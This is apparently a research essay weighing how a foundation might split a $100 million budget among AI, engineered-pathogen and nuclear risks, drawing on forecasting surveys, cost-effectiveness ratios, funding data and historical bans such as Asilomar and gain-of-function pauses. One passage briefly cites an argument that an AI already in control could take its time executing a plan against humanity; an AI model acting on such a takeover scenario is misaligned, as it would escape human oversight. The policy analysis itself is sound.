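Willis and colleagues ask the same questions about each hazard rather than putting them all on a common scale. They ask how the hazard could come about, what it would do, how people could reduce it and how good the evidence is. They count deaths, but also damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They then chart examples of each hazard by the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the harm, and describe the placement as qualitative.

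The chart is meant to help choose the kind of response for each risk. Small asteroids and stronger hurricanes do regional damage that scientists understand fairly well, so existing agencies can start planning for them now. For global dangers with poor evidence, the authors recommend research, measures that would help in many possible futures, and plans that change as knowledge improves.

In this assessment, the evidence is weakest for AI. The authors call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts can't agree on a model of how it would happen, on the probabilities or on how to value the outcomes. They find little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. They mostly treat AI as something that makes other dangers worse, such as when a faulty warning system convinces a leader that missiles are on the way or a generative model helps someone design a pathogen.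 They consider the chance that AI takes control from humanity within a century unknowable, but see no compelling evidence that it could happen in the next thirty years.

Those last two judgements are hard to reconcile. If the likelihood is unknowable, a lack of evidence doesn't make it low, yet most readers will conclude that it is. The authors also call accidental escalation with AI's help "much likelier" than a launch that no human intended. They are still judging probability, but in words, which are harder to check than numbers.

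Evidence about AI has also changed since 2024. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* features a September 2026 paper on American strategy for superintelligence and notes that a growing number of experts think superintelligence is possible. Some of the older attitude persisted for a while, as when a RAND scientist wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns than AI doom. In reply, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argued that an AI system already in control could take as long as it liked to carry out a plan. That reply assumes the loss of control, which is the step with the least evidence. However, a less tangible danger is one that people find harder to picture, and it may still be likely.

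### Dividing a budget without probabilities

Refusing to give numbers does keep people from treating estimates as measurements. Figures like 2.13% and 0.8% look precise, and people multiply them once they are in a table. An emergency agency can often do without such figures. Food stocks and evacuation plans would help after either a nuclear attack or a large eruption, so the agency can prepare them before it decides which disaster is likelier.

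The foundation with $100 million has to decide even if its committee distrusts all the forecasts. Suppose it gives the whole sum to a campaign for tighter limits on pathogen research. The members think a campaign to slow AI would be half as likely to succeed, and that either slowdown would remove a tenth of the risk from its technology. If the two disasters would be equally bad, and we ignore the losses from delay, their decision is correct only if the risk from AI is less than twice the risk from engineered pathogens.

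That factor of two is a probability judgement, even if no one on the committee states it. The tournament's superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe about 2.7 times as likely as one from engineered pathogens, and the specialists' figures imply a ratio of four. The committee may have good reasons to disagree with both groups, but unless it states its factor, its members can't notice the disagreement and nobody else can ask them to explain it.

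Grading the evidence implicitly favors familiar hazards. Willis and colleagues recommend making plans when an assessment has adequate evidence behind it and doing research to reduce the uncertainty about the rest, so familiar hazards get plans and new ones get studies. Waiting for more research does little harm with supervolcanoes, which are no more likely to erupt in ten years' time than now. It could do great harm with a technology that changes every few months, since good evidence of danger may arrive too late to act on. Willis and colleagues list a pause in AI development among the ways to make an AI catastrophe less likely, but a funder can't use their method to decide whether to pay for that before arms control.

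It seems better to use the numbers to test a decision than to avoid them. The committee can work out the ratio at which it would change its mind, here two to one, and then check whether serious estimates fall on both sides of it. Even large uncertainty doesn't affect the choice unless they do, in which case the members know which question to argue about. Willis and colleagues similarly advise planners to test proposals against a wide range of scenarios.

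### What forecasting revealed about nuclear escalation

Leaders already act on probabilities of this kind. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that Vladimir Putin was 50% likely to order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) tell this story in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* to explain why the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, wanted to find out how far such estimates can be trusted.

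They ran three workshops in 2024, on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Each brought together twelve to fourteen people, including practised forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on the country concerned. The participants read four scenarios set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They then estimated the chance that the crisis would climb from each step to the next:

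1. a hundred more deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. American nuclear use
5. a nuclear strike on an American state

Multiplying the chances along a route gives the probability of reaching the top that way. In one of the Chinese scenarios, the participants' answers differed by a factor of about 10 to the power of 20. If the crisis happened once every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out nuclear war after eleven seconds on average, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

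Multiplication explains some of this. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance arrives at one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% arrives at one in 10 billion. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10 for each step and by a factor of 100,000 for the war.

Kwong and colleagues say the uncertainty comes mainly from real disagreement about escalation, which forecasting only revealed. This is mostly persuasive, since differences of many orders of magnitude remained after they set aside the most extreme answers. But they also report that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, so part of the spread must come from confusion. Even so, skill with numbers doesn't eliminate the spread. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London, and their answers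 spanned about seven orders of magnitude.

Kwong and colleagues had hoped to learn whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with Russia or China. No such comparison came anywhere near statistical significance. If experts can't rank three nuclear crises against one another, the fairly similar medians from the tournament, 4% and 8% for a nuclear catastrophe this century, should not reassure anyone much. A median is the middle of a group, and it would be the same if everyone else in the group were far away from it. (The tournament did ask an easier question in one respect, since forecasters didn't have to follow a particular crisis step by step.)

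The exercise was more useful for finding out what people disagreed about. Most participants stressed in conversation how hard it was to predict how a crisis would unfold, but their estimates implied that they were quite sure. On average, they gave a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would come about by the route they thought most likely, out of sixteen. Yet in every scenario, participants picked at least five different routes as the most likely. One participant was almost certain that a North Korean crisis would escalate directly to a strike on an American state, while another was certain that it would escalate through every step.

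Participants agreed more about where prevention would do the most good. Kwong and colleagues used each person's figures to calculate how much a 1% cut in the chance of each step would lower the chance of all-out war. Because this measure is relative, two people can get the same answer even if one thinks war is a thousand times more likely than the other does. In all three workshops the later steps mattered most, partly because most routes to all-out war pass through them. Early nuclear alerts also stood out, since participants' figures implied a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary's alert would come before a hundred people had died. But when the organisers told participants which step mattered most by their own figures and asked for a practical way to make it less likely, participants often struggled to think of one. Most recommended what they would have recommended before the exercise.

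## What would extra effort achieve in each field?

To choose where to spend its $100 million, the foundation also needs to know what extra effort would achieve in each field. People who compare charitable causes usually ask how big a problem is, how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and how much effort already goes into it.

### Three ratios

The career-advice organisation behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the method to Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Used informally, the method can lead to double counting. Someone may call a problem tractable because nobody has tried the easy things yet, and then give it further credit for being neglected. The quantitative version avoids this by defining each factor as a ratio:

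- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels out the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 10 million lives, that a 10% increase in resources would solve another 0.2% of it, and that the field now spends $50 million a year. An extra $1 million is a 2% increase, which would solve 0.04% of the problem and save 4,000 lives.

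This is V from the first section, as long as "good done" already accounts for what people lose through delay. An analyst can ignore that condition for vaccine research, but not for efforts to slow a technology.

Neglectedness matters only if returns diminish. They are usually assumed to be logarithmic, which means that every doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem. If the share solved is k × ln(x), where x is current spending and k is a constant, one more dollar solves k ÷ x of the problem. An extra dollar therefore does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times the funding, if the two problems are equally important and equally tractable. The gap is smaller for a large grant, because the grant uses up the best opportunities. Suppose one field has $100 million and the other $1 billion, and a doubling would solve 1% of either problem. The foundation's $100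 million would then solve 1% of the first problem and 0.14% of the second, a ratio of about seven.

Differences in tractability can easily outweigh this. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling resources might cut the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but by only 1% where it is slow.

### What each field receives

Private giving to AI safety has grown fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, with total giving of about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of its entries are best guesses, and some money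 is counted twice because funders give through one another.

Little of this money clearly goes toward slowing AI. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, includes speed limits, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. He is providing $34.1 million of the fund's main 2026 round, though he has other priorities. The Future of Life Institute, which warns of a race to replace people, listed grants of $7.08 million for 2025. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to rough calculations of this kind, warns against defining a problem broadly when estimating its importance but narrowly when counting the spending on it. Counting all the danger from AI but only those two sums would make an extra dollar look about 45 times as valuable as it would if the full $1.85 billion were counted.

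Biosecurity totals depend even more on the definition. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* puts private giving at about $1 billion a year, of which the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation supply some $700 million. Most of the money goes to disease surveillance, vaccines and research into how pathogens cause illness. Only about 4% goes to the priorities of people worried about global catastrophes. That funding has since grown, as Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026. The same analysis puts government spending at up to $100 billion a year worldwide, but these figures are rough. It first gave the American share as 90%, but a reader pointed out that it had treated a five-year budget request as one year's spending and corrected the share to about 25%.

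American officials still see a large funding gap. ASPR (2026), the federal agency for emergency preparedness, estimates that medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs need $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, about $33.5 billion more than they would get at the proposed 2026 funding level. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* (2026) reports that the authority that develops these products has $1.8 billion this year and wants $13.7 billion in 2027. The agencies estimated this need without considering competing priorities, so it is weak evidence of what an extra dollar would achieve. None of the money would slow any research.

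Nuclear risk reduction has the least private money. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts the worldwide total at about $45 million a year, with less than half going to the work most relevant to a catastrophe. Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest remaining private funder, awarded seven organisations a total of $3.2 million in October 2025 (*$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025).

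| Field | Private giving per year | Government spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $570 million (2025); $1.85 billion expected (2026) | Not in these totals |
| Biosecurity | About $1 billion | Up to $100 billion worldwide; $24.3 billion in the US (2023) |
| Nuclear risk reduction | About $45 million | About $2.3 billion in the US, civilian programmes only |

Private funders are giving about 41 times as much to AI safety as to nuclear risk reduction. With logarithmic returns and everything else equal, an extra dollar for AI safety would do a forty-first as much good as an extra dollar for nuclear risk reduction. But the nuclear field has more money if we count the American government's $2.3 billion and leave out government spending on AI safety. It seems best to count only money spent on the same kind of work the funder would support. Federal spending on securing nuclear material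 doesn't replace private meetings between Russian and American scientists, so a foundation that pays for such meetings should probably count only the $45 million in private funding.

AI safety is also becoming less neglected. If tractability has stayed the same, the growth from $570 million to $1.85 billion cut the value of an extra dollar by more than two-thirds in a year. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, thinks the field may be heading for a funding shock and asks how much money it could use well. Coefficient Giving says that it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In nuclear policy, money seems to be the tighter limit. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, one call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, including more than $68 million in promising requests, and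 a group of funders awarded $5.4 million. Longview raises money for this work, so it has a reason to call the requests promising, but even if only a quarter of them were good, most of the good ones went unfunded.

### The 2024 nuclear survey

Spending totals show how neglected a field is, but judging its tractability requires other evidence. For nuclear weapons, the best source is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which reports what 110 experts and 41 superforecasters expected particular policies to achieve. The experts had at least five years' experience in nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024.

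The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The third of experts who guessed the experts' median least accurately had a median estimate of 25% themselves, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the most accurate third.

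Participants thought a conflict between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across several conflicts. The median expert saw a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and the United States by 2030 and said it would roughly triple the risk. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and said it would a little more than double the risk. An accidental nuclear explosion would leave the median forecast unchanged, though about 15% of participants would lower theirs because the shock might push leaders to act.

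In these answers, participants could consider everything an event implied about the state of the world. For policies, Williams and colleagues told them to count only the policy's own effects. For example, a new arms treaty might be a sign that relations had already improved, and participants had to leave that improvement out. This makes the policy answers much more useful to a funder than the difference between two scenarios.

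They also estimated the chance that governments would decide within three years to adopt each policy, with and without $500 million for a non-profit team working towards it.

| Median answers | Experts: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption, without and with the money | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Superforecasters: chance of adoption, without and with the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15%, 25% | 15% | 10%, 18% |
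| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 15%, 30% | 10% | 7%, 10% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 20%, 30% | 7% | 9%, 12% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban | 10% | 6.5%, 10% | 5% | 5%, 7% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 10%, 20% | 3% | 4%, 5% |
| Treaty against making more fissile material | 9% | 5%, 6.5% | 3% | 5%, 9% |

The crisis network would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a secure line to one another. It would be more robust than today's hotlines and could connect several leaders at once. Supporters pointed to the Cuban Missile Crisis, while doubters replied that some states have ignored the hotlines they already have. In a failsafe review, each government would look for ways a false alarm, a technical fault or human error could lead to a launch. Experts thought all six policies together would cut the risk by about half, and superforecasters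 thought they would cut it by 42%.

These answers may be too hopeful. Most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, where many careers depend on the value of such policies, and more experienced experts expected less from them. Few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, whose governments would have to agree. Williams and colleagues also concede that their list leaned towards restraint, although some experts think larger arsenals would make war less likely.

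### What $500 million might buy

By the experts' medians, the crisis network would lower a 5% risk by a quarter, and the money would add 10 percentage points to its chance of adoption:

0.05 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points

If every such catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, this would save 12,500 lives in expectation, at $40,000 each. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians (0.01 × 0.15 × 0.08) gives a reduction of about 0.012 percentage points, or 1,200 lives at about $420,000 each. Most of this tenfold difference comes from the superforecasters' lower estimate of the risk. Even $420,000 is far below the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley used for American policy.

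A product of medians is only illustrative, however, because someone who gives the median answer to one question may be far from the median on another. Suppose three people put the risk at 20%, 5% and 1%, and expect a policy to cut that risk by 5%, 25% and 40% respectively. Their own estimates of the reduction are then 1, 1.25 and 0.4 percentage points. The median of those estimates is 1 point, but multiplying the median risk by the median effect gives 1.25.

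This happened in the survey, where each participant's answers imply a reduction in percentage points. The median reduction from the network was 0.85 points among experts and 0.1 among superforecasters, lower than the 1.25 and 0.15 from multiplying the medians. The estimated effect of funding is also smaller. The median expert thought funding would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, which would raise it from 15% to 21%, not 25%. With these figures, the result for experts falls from 0.125 points to about 0.05, and the result for superforecasters falls from 0.012 to about 0.003. These are still products of medians, though with fewer steps. An average over all the experts would probably be higher, since a quarter of them thought the network would remove at least 4.4 points.

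The method of calculation also changes which policy looks best. Multiplying the medians in the table puts failsafe reviews ahead of the network, at 0.15 points to 0.125. Calculating separately from each participant's figures puts the network slightly ahead, at 0.05 points to 0.04. Participants also favored the network when they ranked the policies for funding.

Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness at all. Nuclear winter could push the death toll far above 10 million, and much of the value of preventing war may come from preventing such rare, enormous wars, which they did not ask about. This omission is a good reason to treat $40,000 per life as very rough, and it suggests the true cost is lower.

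The foundation has $100 million, a fifth of the sum in the survey. If returns were constant, that money would remove 0.025 points. If returns were logarithmic, starting from the field's $45 million a year, the first $100 million would remove about 0.06 points, nearly half of what $500 million would.

### The break-even for AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel gave a median risk of catastrophe by 2050 of 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. These figures don't show how likely money is to change the pace, but a funder can still calculate how large an effect it would need. If a slowdown removes the whole 4 points of risk, $500 million would have to raise the chance of a slowdown by about 3.1 percentage points (0.125 ÷ 4) to match the 0.125-point reduction from the crisis network.

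That treats the two catastrophes as equal, although the AI panel's threshold was 10% of humanity, about 830 million people, and the nuclear survey's was 10 million. If we count only the minimum deaths, the slowdown would save 33 million lives in expectation and the network grant 12,500. The break-even drops to 0.04%, or about one chance in 2,700.

This favors AI too much, because many nuclear catastrophes would kill far more than 10 million people. In the 2022 tournament, nuclear specialists gave a 3.4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Comparing that with the 5% for 10 million deaths by 2045, and allowing for the extra five years, implies that roughly half of nuclear catastrophes would reach the higher threshold. The average toll would then be at least 420 million, and the break-even about 1.6%. But the comparison is shaky, because superforecasters in 2022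 gave the larger disaster a 1.83% chance by 2050, while those in 2024 gave the smaller one only a 1% chance by 2045. The extra five years can't easily explain that difference.

A deliberate slowdown would probably close only part of the gap between the scenarios, which would raise the break-even. If it removed one point instead of four, every break-even would be four times as high.

| How the funder counts the harm | Slowdown removes 4 points | Slowdown removes 1 point |
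|---|---|---|
| Every catastrophe counts the same | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Half of nuclear catastrophes kill a tenth of humanity | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| Only the minimum deaths count | 0.04% | 0.15% |

The funder also has to believe that progress would otherwise be rapid and that the campaign could nearly halt it. All these break-evens ignore L, the loss from delay, which is probably tiny for a hotline but could be very large for AI.

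The nuclear survey offers some guidance on whether $500 million could add 3 points, or even 1.6. Experts thought that sum would add 3.5 points to the chance that every nuclear-armed state ratifies the test ban, and 1.5 points to the chance of a treaty against making fissile material. For a successor to New START, the 25 experts who answered gave 5 points. A near-halt to AI would require governments and companies to give up much more than any of these treaties would, so its figure should probably be lower, though the AI companies' public support for slowing may help. If the money added only one point, a slowdown would beat the crisis network only for someone who thinks the typical nuclear catastrophe would be much smaller than an AI one. On these numbers, the case for putting AI first therefore depends more on the death toll than on any evidence that money can slow AI.

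The same calculation can be done for pathogen research. Biorisk specialists in the tournament put the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity at 3% by 2100. If tighter limits cut that risk by a tenth, or 0.3 percentage points, the money would have to raise the limits' chance of adoption by about 42 points if every catastrophe counts the same, or by 21 points if half of nuclear catastrophes are that large. Such increases would be hard to achieve, but a domestic rule on research funding is much easier to change than the plans of several governments and companies.

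### Objections to reasoning at the margin

Treaties tend to succeed or fail as a whole, so a campaign that falls just short may achieve nothing. As Feng argues, neglectedness is a valid criterion when returns diminish, but returns to a treaty campaign may rise instead. If a campaign needs $300 million and has raised $250 million, the next $50 million is worth more than all the money before it, and a neglected campaign is a poor choice for a donor giving alone. However, funders rarely know where the threshold is. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $1 billion of extra spending, each $100 million would add 10 percentage points to the chance of success, so expected returns would be steady despite the all-or-nothing outcome. The survey avoids this problem by asking directly for the chance of adoption, but its answers apply to $500 million, and the foundation shouldn't assume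 that $100 million would achieve a fifth of that chance.

Neglect may also mean that others looked and found nothing worth funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglect is probably a weak guide to the impact of extra funding when other funders are well informed and have similar values, even if returns diminish as funding grows. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of nuclear work, left the field after giving $104 million to 87 organisations from 2014. According to Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the foundation's board saw significant evidence that the grants had worked but decided there was "no longer a line of sight" to its goal.

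That goal was to end production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025, so the board's decision is weak evidence about the value of a crisis hotline. *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* argues that MacArthur left good, cheap opportunities behind. Another fund had planned to give about $10 million a year, but the money disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which was unrelated to the merits of nuclear policy. A lack of funding suggests that more effort would achieve little only when a funder with the same goals has examined the same opportunities and turned them down.

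For AI, the more serious problem is that slowing can increase the risk by shifting work to less careful developers. Tractability is usually a positive number in these calculations, which hides this possibility. If a slowdown has a three-in-four chance of lowering the risk by 4 points and a one-in-four chance of raising it by 4, the expected reduction is 2 points, and the break-even doubles from 3.1% to 6.3%. At even odds, the expected reduction is zero, and the campaign isn't worthwhile at any level of funding. Nuclear measures carry some of this danger too. In the survey, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority to launch would raise the risk, because it could slow a response in a crisis and weaken deterrence.

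A funder can reduce this danger by choosing measures that also bind rivals. Manifund's bulletin describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier AI companies to inspect one another. It also describes funders who support international agreements and their verification. Such measures are harder to achieve than a rule for one country's companies, so the funder accepts a lower p to avoid a negative r. That seems a good trade if the alternative is a campaign that might help the least careful developer.

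Finally, the framework ranks problems rather than the interventions a foundation would fund. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* describes a two-step method of comparing problems by the three factors and then looking for good interventions within the best ones. Someone who stops after the first step can easily pick a poor project in a promising field. By the experts' median estimates, $500 million spent on failsafe reviews would reduce nuclear risk 22 times as much as the same money spent on the fissile material treaty. A gap that wide within one field could reverse most rankings between fields. The three factors are still useful for deciding where to look first, particularly where nobody has estimated what a specific measure would do. But once the foundation has a hotline proposal and an AI inspection proposal, it should compare the two directly.

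## Which dangerous technologies have been slowed, and does AI resemble them?

Nuclear experts could estimate the chance that governments would adopt a crisis hotline, but a funder has less evidence for estimating the chance of an AI slowdown. The best available evidence may be what happened when people tried to hold back other technologies.

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews more than a dozen such attempts and looks for patterns. Bans tend to work when:

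- the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, or the use is obvious
- few people want the technology
- a single body makes the decision and enforces it

Efforts to slow a technology tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong reasons to want it, and when many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

In the 1990s the US government tried to limit exports of strong encryption, but code is easy to copy, and it spread everywhere over the internet. A 2006 US law against online gambling worked better because it stopped banks and card companies from processing the payments. Some Americans still found ways to gamble, but no large industry developed to serve them. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning with little trouble, mainly because hardly anyone wanted it.

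Sandberg also finds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself, because scientists work in the open and need grants, while criminals are already breaking the law. Decades of drug prohibition left drug use widespread but drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. A ban on a dangerous technology could likewise stop the most careful people first, which would make r negative.

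All of the bans had gaps, but a slowdown can work despite gaps. A more serious weakness is that Sandberg drew the conditions from these same examples, so the examples can't be used to test them.

### How common is restraint?

Grace argues that people overestimate the economic forces behind technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Nobody opposed penicillin during those eleven years, so the delay shows that demand alone doesn't make a technology inevitable. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

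Nuclear power was slowed too. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No federal law banned new reactors, though some states blocked them. Stricter safety rules helped make them too expensive, so a government can greatly slow a valuable technology without prohibiting it.

Governments have given up weapons as well. They began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for weapons that would scatter radioactive dust, even after an attempt at a treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

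These lists can't provide a success rate, because nobody has made a matching list of failed attempts. They may overstate restraint by including projects that engineers found unworkable or too expensive, such as nuclear-powered aircraft. They may also understate it, because machines that nobody built leave few records. It's hard to say which error is larger. The lists do refute the claim Grace most wants to dispute, that restraint never happens.

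Grace adds that an AI system likely to destroy the world is worthless even to its makers, so economic pressure doesn't force them to build it. That is true of the final system if its makers know what it would do. But AI companies can sell every earlier model, and they may disagree about which model is dangerous. Governments have more often abandoned projects that were years from profitable use and belonged to a single institution, and neither is true of AI.

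### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In 1973 American biologists joined pieces of DNA from different organisms and copied them inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses.

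The signatories had no power to enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the scientists it funded.

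The pause itself delayed a few laboratories by several months, and the rules that followed probably caused longer delays. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because its work with the human insulin gene required the highest level of containment. But Genentech made human insulin in bacteria the same year, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982, so the delay to medicine was probably short. Officials relaxed most of the restrictions as researchers gained experience without accidents.

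The oversight has lasted much longer than the pause. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the nearly fifty-year-old guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes red tape for low-risk work.

### Gain-of-function research since 2014

In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused this work for about a year. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and that October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily.

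The pause affected about twenty projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them. It ended in December 2017, after a little over three years, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review. Few projects went through that review afterward. The pause therefore directly delayed about ten projects by up to three years, though it may also have discouraged scientists from proposing others. It did not apply to privately funded laboratories or to foreign ones without American funding.

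In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension and asked for a replacement policy within 120 days, but officials took about fourteen months. According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, the suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and these remain halted under the policy of July 2026. The new policy appears to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules focused on a list of especially dangerous ones. Anyone who breaks it can lose federal funding and eligibility for new life-science grants for up to five years.

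SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The tuberculosis projects suggest it is already too strict in places. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so halting this work probably does little to prevent a global catastrophe, while patients may lose better treatments. In the terms of the first section, halting these projects adds to L and hardly anything to r.

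A ban on federal funding may not stop research, because others can pay for it. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private funders carried on, and several states paid for stem cell research so that it wouldn't move abroad. The new policy on pathogen research also leaves other funding sources open, though fewer private funders are likely to step in because the work has less commercial appeal than stem cell research.

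### Mirror life since 2024

In December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for an end to efforts to create mirror bacteria, and asked funders not to pay for such work. They explained the danger in a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of the signatories had wanted to build mirror cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up a project to do so. In 2025, scientists and policymakers met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss where research should stop.

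The American policy of July 2026 made part of this request a funding rule. Huxiu reports that no government has yet passed a law against mirror life. Scientists are divided over a ban. The restraint has held for two years and led researchers to abandon a few projects, but chemists can still make mirror-image molecules for medicine.

That is a very good result for the effort, but the test has been easy. Nobody could have made a mirror organism in those two years anyway, and no company or army has shown much interest in one. Sandberg mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before most people have heard of it, when few people see a reason to act. The mirror-life scientists did act in time, but if the last technical steps become cheap in fifteen years, a single determined laboratory will matter more than the present agreement among scientists.

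### Nuclear weapons since 1963

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, nearly all other states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Sandberg notes that governments failed to keep the basic science secret but could still restrict materials and key components. Sandberg also notes that political pressure has done more than law to sustain the system.

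Countries limited nuclear testing in stages. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop tests in the air, under water and in space, and moved them underground. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because several states, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon, and nobody has exploded a larger bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

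The limits on the two largest arsenals have fared worse. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after fifteen years in force. The world's stock of warheads is still about five-sixths smaller than at its peak in 1986, even though some of the agreements behind the cuts have ended.

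Inspections are cheap compared with defence budgets, but states that gave up weapons may have made a much greater sacrifice in security. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine might never have been able to use those warheads, but its experience makes it harder to persuade other governments to disarm.

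### How AI compares

Frontier AI needs two rows in a comparison, because training a new model and running a published one are very different to control.

| | Large, visible infrastructure? | Little demand? | Few decision-makers? | How the restraint has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No, ordinary laboratories | No, scientists were eager | Partly, a small field with few funders | Apparently complete, for seven months |
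| Gain-of-function research | Partly, high-containment laboratories | Mostly, little commercial interest | Only for US federal grants | Well for those grants, not for other money |
| Mirror life | No, small specialised laboratories | Yes | Partly, a few groups in several countries | Two years so far, with no serious challenge |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No, some states want them badly | Partly, a few states supply the materials | Slowed the spread; arms limits have lapsed |
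| Training frontier AI | Yes, very large data centres | No | Partly, few chip suppliers but rival companies and states | Short delays at single companies |
| Running open AI models | No | No | No | Hardly at all |

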